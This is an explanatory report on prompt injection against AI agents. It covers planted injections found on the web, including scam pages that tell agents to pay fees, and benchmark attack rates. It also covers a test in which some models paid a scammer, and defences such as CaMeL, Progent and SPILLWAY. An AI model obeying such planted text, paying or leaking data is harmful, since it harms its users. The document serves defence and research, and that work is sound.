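EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and the calendar attack were researchers' demonstrations. In 2026, several security teams searched the web for prompt injections that other people had planted and found many attempts but no confirmed victims.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the phrase matches were harmless text about prompt injection, such as security articles. The genuine attempts were mainly pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, efforts to keep AI systems off the site, and promotion of the site owner's business.

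A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these were crude. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion, calling the technique "actively weaponized". Its best example is a scam advertisement for sunglasses whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believes this is the first known malicious attempt to deceive an AI system that checks advertisements, but knows of no such attempt that succeeded.

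Unit 42's wider figures are closer to Google's findings. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output, and the text on one page was only meant to make it repeat the word "cabbage" five million times. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, although the aim of an attempt is little evidence of whether it could work. In 37.8% of cases, the text was not hidden.

In April, the security company Forcepoint described ten more examples, including attempts to steal keys and delete files. One page gave an agent complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Unit 42 had also reported a $5,000 PayPal request, quite possibly the same one. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Forcepoint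 found identical templates on several sites and took them as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

The clearest evidence of criminal intent came in July. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The scammer used text invisible to human visitors to tell AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and to give them ways to pay. The scammer also filled the site with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the error would be likely to find it. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories that led to similar sites. One of those sites, a fake blog about running, was already on Unit 42's list in March, so the operation had been active for months.

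Zscaler's research director suspects that the scammer kept the price low to stay within the spending limits people set for their agents, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. To test whether the scam could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment. Four made the payment: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so those payments probably did not result from the site's request. Even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the site also asked human visitors to pay.

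A second site that Zscaler found imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the official address. None of the 26 models treated it as the official site when they also had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 did so in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

Criminals are discussing these methods. Help Net Security reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. AI-related discussion as a whole grew by 45%, so part of the rise reflects a general interest in AI. Bitsight counted posts, which may never lead to an attack.

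The lack of confirmed victims is less reassuring than it seems, because a scan of web pages can find hostile text but cannot show what an agent did after reading it. A successful theft might also look to the user like a correctly completed task. These surveys covered public websites, whereas EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and the calendar attack all arrived in private accounts, which outside researchers cannot scan.

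## Can models learn to tell orders from data?

Models can learn to ignore most hostile instructions, and the best models of late 2026 are far more reliable at this than those of a year earlier. But no developer has produced a model that ignores every hostile instruction. Developers either train the model to resist such instructions or mark and screen the text before the model reads it.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

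*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed teaching models to prioritize the developer's system prompt over the user's message, and both over text that tools return. The researchers trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones, such as a request that a cooking assistant answer in Spanish, and to respond as if it had never seen those that conflicted. They trained it to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results.

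A model trained this way should summarise an email that says "forward the mailbox" without forwarding anything. Some developers now build such rankings into their models, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

The ranking can fail when hostile text appears to come from a higher-ranked source. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI safety company Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Ranking instructions also doesn't help against the false data that Choi and colleagues planted, because that data contains no instructions.

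### StruQ and SecAlign

In *StruQ* (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues tried to give the model separate inputs for instructions and data. A program in front of the model puts the developer's instruction in one field and outside text in another. It separates the fields with reserved markers and deletes those markers from any outside text, so an attacker can't forge the start of a new instruction field. The researchers then trained the model on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data field, where the correct answer responded only to the developer's instruction.

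Simple attacks almost never worked on the resulting models. But a search algorithm with access to a model's internal calculations could still find strings that made the model follow instructions in the data field more than half the time.

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained the model on pairs of answers. For each input x that contains an injection, one answer follows the real instruction and the other follows the injected one. Training widens this gap, compared with the original model:

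log P(answer to the real instruction | x) − log P(answer to the injected instruction | x)

The model thus learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. SecAlign reduced attack success rates to below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those used in its training. In 2025, Pandya and colleagues designed an attack that targets how a model distributes its attention over the text. It succeeded up to 70% of the time against StruQ and SecAlign.

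Both methods still send the two fields to the model as one sequence, so the separation depends on training. They also suit a program with one fixed instruction and one block of data better than an agent, which receives new outside text after every tool call.

### Training against an automated attacker

Developers also use software to find attacks that work, then train the model on them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes four automated methods Google used to attack Gemini. Generating a wide enough variety of attacks is difficult.

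In a November 2026 experiment, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

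The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both with three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the other failed in 11. The sample was small, and the team had chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break, but three of its four set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to an attack tool's tendency to reuse a trick once it works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, so that thousands of rewordings teach the model to resist only a few techniques.

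PIPETTE rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The training did not make the agent less useful. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before training and 64.95% after.

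### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes the input instead of the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft described three versions in 2024:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the outside text, and the system prompt tells the model to obey nothing between them.
- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all the words, so an injected line reads "forward^the^mailbox^to^this^address". The model sees the mark throughout the text and not only at its edges.
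- **Encoding** converts the outside text into another format, such as Base64, which a capable model can decode but which looks nothing like an ordinary instruction.

In tests on GPT models, spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to under 2%. It needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to a model someone else runs. Microsoft uses it with hardened system prompts and a screening service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

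An attacker who learns a fixed delimiter can imitate it, though developers can prevent this by choosing a random one for each request. The larger problem is that the model still has to understand the text to summarise it, so a persuasive instruction can influence the model even with a random mark between every word. Weaker models also often misread encoded text.

### Screening what the model reads

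A classifier is a separate model that estimates whether text contains an attack. If it flags an attack, the runtime can delete the text, stop the task or warn the user. The Frontier Model Forum also describes classifiers that examine a model's output or its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

Screening can stop an attack but also keep the agent from completing the user's task. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, including the information the user wanted. Against one attack in the Qwen3-4B experiment, it blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks, Help Net Security reports.

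A classifier also has to recognise the attack. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by wording its instructions as if for a human reader. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) point out in *SPILLWAY* that using a larger language model as the judge doesn't remove this weakness, because the judge may read the attacker's text too. They tested three defences that rely on a model's judgement, using 12 combinations of agent model and task type. Each defence let some attacks through in at least seven of the combinations.

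### How current models perform

Many published figures are for direct attacks, which the user types, rather than indirect ones. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model therefore failed against about one in 35 indirect attacks, compared with one in 10,000 direct attacks.

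The larger GPT-6 Astra scored the same 99.99% on direct attacks but failed in 8.5% of indirect ones, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The figures for Sol and Astra may come from different tests, so they don't establish that Sol is safer.

Gray Swan tests models from several developers. Its indirect injection benchmark gives an attacker up to 15 attempts, and the version Anthropic used in July had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools and screen control. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company at that time.

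Google has since caught up. In Gray Swan's December results, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest failure rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind, iAfrica reports. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Opus 5's 2.0% in July would have ranked first, but the two sets of scores are probably not comparable because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now lists a version 2.0 of the benchmark.

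PromptArmor describes its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% contradicts that.

The setting matters as much as the model. Anthropic considers browsing especially exposed because every page, advertisement and script may carry hostile text, and because a browser agent can do so many things in response. Results from Anthropic's tests of its own models show the difference:

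| Model (2026) | Setting | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen | 17.8% on the first attempt; 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
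| Opus 5, July | Browsing | 3.70% | The Space Lab |
| Opus 5, July | Browsing, with safeguards | 0 of 129 scenarios | The Space Lab |

VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes on its tests of a new model. Digital Applied (2026) takes the Fable 5 result from that model's card. The test allowed the attacker 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 had scored 2.09% on the same measure.

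According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the safeguards for Opus 5 were probes, which look for injections in what the model reads, and a classifier, which reviews risky actions. The perfect result therefore reflects the whole system, not the model alone. It also leaves some uncertainty about the true rate of successful attacks. If that rate were 2.3%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still show no successful attacks about one time in 20.

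### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test contains attacks written by people who had not seen the defence. Developers can also train on published attacks or tune a filter to them. SPILLWAY, for example, has a rule that deletes text in the exact format of a widely used test attack. It has other protections, but its perfect score against that format is little evidence of how the rule would handle a new wording. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models cannot memorise them from training data. The attacks are still fixed, though, while an attacker can learn from failed attempts.

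The main study of adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search, human testers and, where they had access, the model's internal calculations.

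Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. Against spotlighting, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Their success rate against Meta's version of SecAlign was 96%.

These rates apply to a determined attacker with many attempts, and the study did not test the commercial systems of late 2026. But it shows that a low score on a fixed test is poor evidence of resistance to such an attacker. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports a more recent example involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside firm recorded no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

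Direct attacks show a similar gap between a single prompt and a conversation in which the attacker can respond to refusals. In Cisco's tests of 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 18.1% with single prompts to 73.3% in conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so a model's single-prompt rate cannot be used to predict its rate in conversations.

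### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attacks would therefore probably fail against someone who can try 100 times.

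The results of a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan are consistent with this. Participants launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. More than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, yet every system failed at least once. However, the formula often gives too high a figure for real models. The table compares the formula's figures with published results, including those for Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

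| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that p is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose half the scenarios are impossible to break and each attempt on the other half succeeds 9.4% of the time. The average is 4.7%, but after 100 attempts nearly all the breakable scenarios have been broken, so the total stops near 50%. Attempts that reuse one trick also tend to fail together.

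Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, so the formula gives too low a figure. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an agent, where the intended victim sees nothing, and send only the version that worked. Some attacks work on other models too, and Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the share at 15% to 50%.

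The number of targets also matters. If an attacker emails 10,000 people whose agents each have a 0.2% chance of obeying, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the agents all run the same model, results may vary much more from one attack to the next, because one wording could fail on every agent while another works on a large share of them.

### Two arguments that no complete defence exists

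*The Defense Trilemma* (April 2026) contains a mathematical proof about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) measure how unsafe the model's response to prompt x is, and call the response safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A wrapper D turns x into D(x). Ideally, it would have three properties:

- **Continuity:** a small change in the prompt causes only a small change in the rewritten prompt.
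- **Usefulness:** D(x) = x for every safe prompt, so ordinary requests pass through unaltered.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

No wrapper can have all three properties if f is also continuous and the space of prompts is connected (has no gaps) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. On a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, let z be the first point where f reaches τ. The wrapper leaves every prompt before z unchanged, so by continuity it must leave z unchanged too. Then f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ, and completeness fails.

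The proof has limited practical implications. At z the response is only on the threshold, so a developer could set the threshold cautiously. Showing that clearly unsafe responses remain requires stronger assumptions about how quickly f rises. Real text is also discrete, though the paper has versions of the result for that case. The main proof doesn't cover a filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one, because such a filter isn't continuous. The result also doesn't rule out better training, a different model design, limits on what the agent can do, or a wrapper that spoils some legitimate requests.

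Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that whether an agent should act on something it reads depends on context, which a strict separation of orders from data ignores. For example, a user may tell an agent to do whatever the landlord's email asks, and the agent then has to take instructions from an email. But the agent learns about the context largely through text, which an attacker may be able to forge.

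Suppose a real email from the landlord and a forgery give the model exactly the same input. Better training cannot help the model tell them apart, so it must either obey the forgery or refuse the real request.

This argument assumes that the agent has to act on outside text and has no other way to check it. An agent that verifies the sender through a separate system, or asks the user before paying anyone, has more information than the text provides. Agents with narrower jobs may never have to decide whether to act on such text. The argument also doesn't establish how often agents face text they must act on but can't check, so it is compatible with the steep fall in measured attack success.

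Developers largely accept that the problem will persist. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's coverage of Opus 5. In March 2026, OpenAI compared it to social engineering, in which a fraudster deceives an employee (Lang, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*). Training cannot stop every employee from being deceived, so companies also limit what any one employee can do. Anthropic has described a 1% attack success rate against its browser agent as a meaningful risk. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that security "should not rely on detection alone" and recommends restricting tools and actions in ways that no text in the model's context can override.

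## Can an agent be built so that hostile text cannot direct its actions?

Developers can prevent hostile text from determining an agent's actions if the agent can choose them before it reads the text. Many useful tasks don't allow this, because the agent has to read untrusted text to find out what to do. The designs in this section assume that hostile text can fool the model, and they use ordinary software around the model to limit the consequences.

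Suppose a user tells an agent to "send Bob the document he asked for in yesterday's notes". The notes, which include Bob's email address, are in a shared file that other people can edit. An ordinary agent reads the file into the same context as the user's request. If someone has added a line telling the agent to send the user's tax returns to an outside address, it may do so.

### Two models, only one with tools

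In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

In the example, the privileged model requests yesterday's notes. The controller fetches them, stores them as VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then has the quarantined model find Bob's address and the document's title in VAR1, and the controller stores the answers as VAR2 and VAR3. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the document titled VAR3 and email it to VAR2. The controller fills in the real values only when it makes the calls.

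The line about tax returns now does nothing, because the only model that reads it cannot send anything. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer only if software can verify that the answer is harmless, for instance by checking that it is one of a few fixed categories.

An attacker can still falsify a value. If the notes give a forged address for Bob, the quarantined model may return it, and the controller then emails the document to the attacker, even though the agent has followed its plan exactly. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw two years later, as Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). When Choi and colleagues tested planted false data, a two-model design without further checks reduced attack success only from 49.1% to 25.0%.

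Willison had called his own proposal "pretty bad" from the start. It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails if someone persuades the user to paste hostile text into the request.

### CaMeL: a plan written as code

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The system is called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Following Willison's description, it would handle the request to send Bob a document like this:

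1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of the Python language:

```
notes = read_notes("yesterday")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document he asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address and the title came from the notes, so they inherit the notes' label as untrusted.
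3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might always allow reading notes, but allow sending email only to trusted addresses.
4. If the policy does not allow a call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

The line about tax returns fails because nothing in the program sends them. The forged address fails the policy check because it came from the notes and is not on the user's list of trusted addresses. But Bob's real address also came from the notes. If it isn't on the list either, the user has to approve it, which is safe only if the user knows what Bob's address should be.

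The document's title came from the notes too. An attacker could replace it with the title of a confidential file, and a policy that checks only the recipient would let the assistant send that file to the real Bob. To prevent this, the policy must also check whether Bob may read the document. CaMeL therefore protects the user only if its policies cover every value that an attacker could usefully change.

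The labels also have to stay attached to the data at each step. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's published code lost them when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, which is how the assistant gets Bob's address. With the ordinary policies on, 23.1% of their false-data attacks still succeeded, barely fewer than with no policies. They reported the lost labels to CaMeL's developers as a bug. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values that depend only indirectly on untrusted data. It stopped every false-data attack but also prevented most ordinary work.

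### The rule behind the labels

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older technique for tracking where data comes from and where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out its rules for agents. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Anything made from several inputs takes the least trusted and most secret label among them:

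integrity(result) = trusted only if every input is trusted

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2)

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its context, because the system can't reliably tell which parts influenced it. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The system refuses an action if its labels break a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

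- **Trusted action:** a tool call with real consequences goes ahead only if the decision to make it and the values it uses come from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** information goes out only if everyone who will receive it may read it.

Both policies block the forged address, the first because it came from untrusted notes and the second because the attacker is not allowed to read the document. But the first policy also blocks Bob's genuine address. Developers can relax that policy for some values, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

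An ordinary agent cannot do much under these rules. Once it has read the notes, its whole context counts as untrusted and it can no longer send email. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the main model does not see. If the main model needs information about them, a quarantined model can give a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker may be able to change that answer but cannot fit an instruction into a single yes or no.

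The FIDES paper reports results on AgentDojo, the most widely used test of such defences. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. It pairs each task with attacks planted in the data the agent will read, then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, none succeeded against any of the three designs in the study.

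That perfect result is partly due to the labelling. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they already knew the attacks when they chose the labels. A company would have to label its data correctly without knowing where attacks will appear. The policies also don't hide the sequence of tool calls, from which an observer could infer some private information.

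The policies had a large effect on ordinary work, although FIDES recovered some of it:

| Tasks completed with no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of FIDES's failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. A better model won't fix other failures, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

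### Permissions that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls the agent's tool calls and leaves the agent unchanged. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary software blocks all other calls. A language model writes the policy from the user's request, then proposes updates as the agent gathers more information.

For Bob's document, the first policy might allow only reading yesterday's notes. After the agent has read them, the model would propose allowing it to fetch one document and email one address. A solver, a program that can settle such logical questions exactly, compares the calls the new policy allows with those the old one allowed. An update takes effect automatically only if it adds none:

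calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy

Any other update needs the user's approval. Hostile text may cause the model to propose a dangerous permission, but it can't grant that permission. In this example, the approval request would contain the forged address. If the user approves it without checking the address, the attacker gets the document, just as with CaMeL.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues had the system approve every new permission automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

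Attackers who prepare for Progent succeed more often. Lim and colleagues replayed attacks that another team's software had optimised against Progent, and 10% to 12% succeeded on a small model, GPT-4o mini. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes when writing such policies by hand. Progent also doesn't address attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, because these need no forbidden tool call.

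### Agents that do less

A developer can avoid much of this machinery by building an agent for a narrower job. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025) think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. Their six design patterns apply this principle, and they include Willison's two-model design and CaMeL's method of writing the plan as code.

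| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Affect the choice, if the attacker can write the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Get their own document misjudged |
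| Two models | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Falsify a value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Falsify a value, unless a policy catches it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the step that happens before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If a separate model reads each CV and can return only a score, an applicant's hidden instruction might raise their own score but could not affect anyone else's. Context minimisation helps when the user is the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match the patterns to ten applications. They list three patterns for an email and calendar assistant, but only the two-model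 pattern for a software engineering agent.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally (Conffab, *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*). The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta, because deleting a file counts as changing something even if no data leaves the system.

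The assistant that sends Bob his document has all three properties. A developer could remove one by letting it draft the email but not send it. The rule is easy to apply but coarse, since it treats an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger alike. It also covers only one session at a time, so an agent with a memory could carry hostile text from a session where it was harmless into one where it can do harm.

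### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Most AgentDojo tasks are easy to plan in advance. To pay a bill in a named file, for example, an agent must read the file and send the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of the 97 tasks as needing a new plan along the way. Costa and colleagues used a different criterion, and their percentages imply that the right actions depend on what the agent reads in about 20 tasks. By either count, AgentDojo favours designs that fix the plan early.

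AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan partway through. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each contains at least one useful instruction from a third party, such as a prompt to log in on a shop's checkout page, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions fails. The researchers paired the tasks with planted attacks to make 560 test cases.

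These results are for agents running GPT-4o. Tool Filter picks the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest. DRIFT also makes a plan at the start, but a model can approve departures from it.

| Defence on AgentDyn | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
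| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL failed every task because it writes its whole program before it reads anything. Its perfect security score therefore means little here, since an agent that gets nothing done is also useless to an attacker. Progent can change its policy during a task, but it set permissions badly when there were many tools, and the mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything the agent needed. Meta's version of SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of tasks, with a 9.0% attack success rate.

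AgentDyn may somewhat underrate designs that rely on a person's approval, because the researchers told agents to finish without asking for confirmation after they kept stopping to ask. The attacks were a standard kind that newer models resist well, so AgentDyn is better evidence about the work lost to defenses than about security.

Progent lowers the task completion rate much more in some tests than in others. In Choi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-5.2, the rate fell by about five percentage points. Lim and colleagues used three smaller models, which also had to write the policies, and the rate fell from 54.0% to 43.7%. On AgentDyn, it fell from 53.3% to 6.7% with GPT-4o and from 51.7% to 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers cannot assume that a result on short, predictable tasks will hold for an assistant that handles whatever its user asks.

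### Checking only where an action goes

Lim and colleagues' own system, SPILLWAY, mainly checks the destination of each action and does not hold the agent to a plan. The agent may send something to an address if the user named that address or a tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as the sender field of an email. An address that appears only in ordinary text fails the check.

Bob's address in the notes is such a case, so SPILLWAY would at first refuse to send the document. Fixed rules or a second model can then reverse the refusal if the user's request implies that recipient. This reversal is the weak point because the second model can be wrong. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the second model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. To prevent this, SPILLWAY deletes text that looks like an injected instruction and never lets the second model approve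 a destination that appeared in the deleted text.

Lim and colleagues compared the overhead of several defences on AgentDojo. One of them, MELON, runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and checks whether it still tries to make the same calls. The completion and attack figures below are averages over three small models. The extra calls and seconds are for one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with Slack tasks listed first and office tasks second.

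| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate | Extra model calls per task | Extra seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 30.5% | None | None |
| MELON | 52.6% | 9.4% | 5.3 and 3.3 | 4.9 and 7.9 |
| Progent | 43.7% | 3.1% | 8.7 and 5.9 | 1.6 and 2.3 |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 1.6% | 9.9 and 9.6 | 9.9 and 10.5 |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 0% | 0.4 and 0.2 | Under 0.5 |

SPILLWAY also prevented every attack on AgentDyn from redirecting an action, and agents using it completed an average of 44.8% of their tasks while under attack. The closest competitor, ROPE, which has a model decide in advance which sources a task may draw on, completed 38.5%.

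These results come from SPILLWAY's developers, who had to tell the system which tools and fields mattered in each test. The attack figures count only actions sent to a destination the user never named. SPILLWAY's destination check doesn't stop an attacker from putting false information into a message to the right person. CaMeL doesn't fully prevent that either, but a policy can check its labels. SPILLWAY can handle more open-ended tasks because it controls less.

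### Who writes the policy, and who reads the prompt

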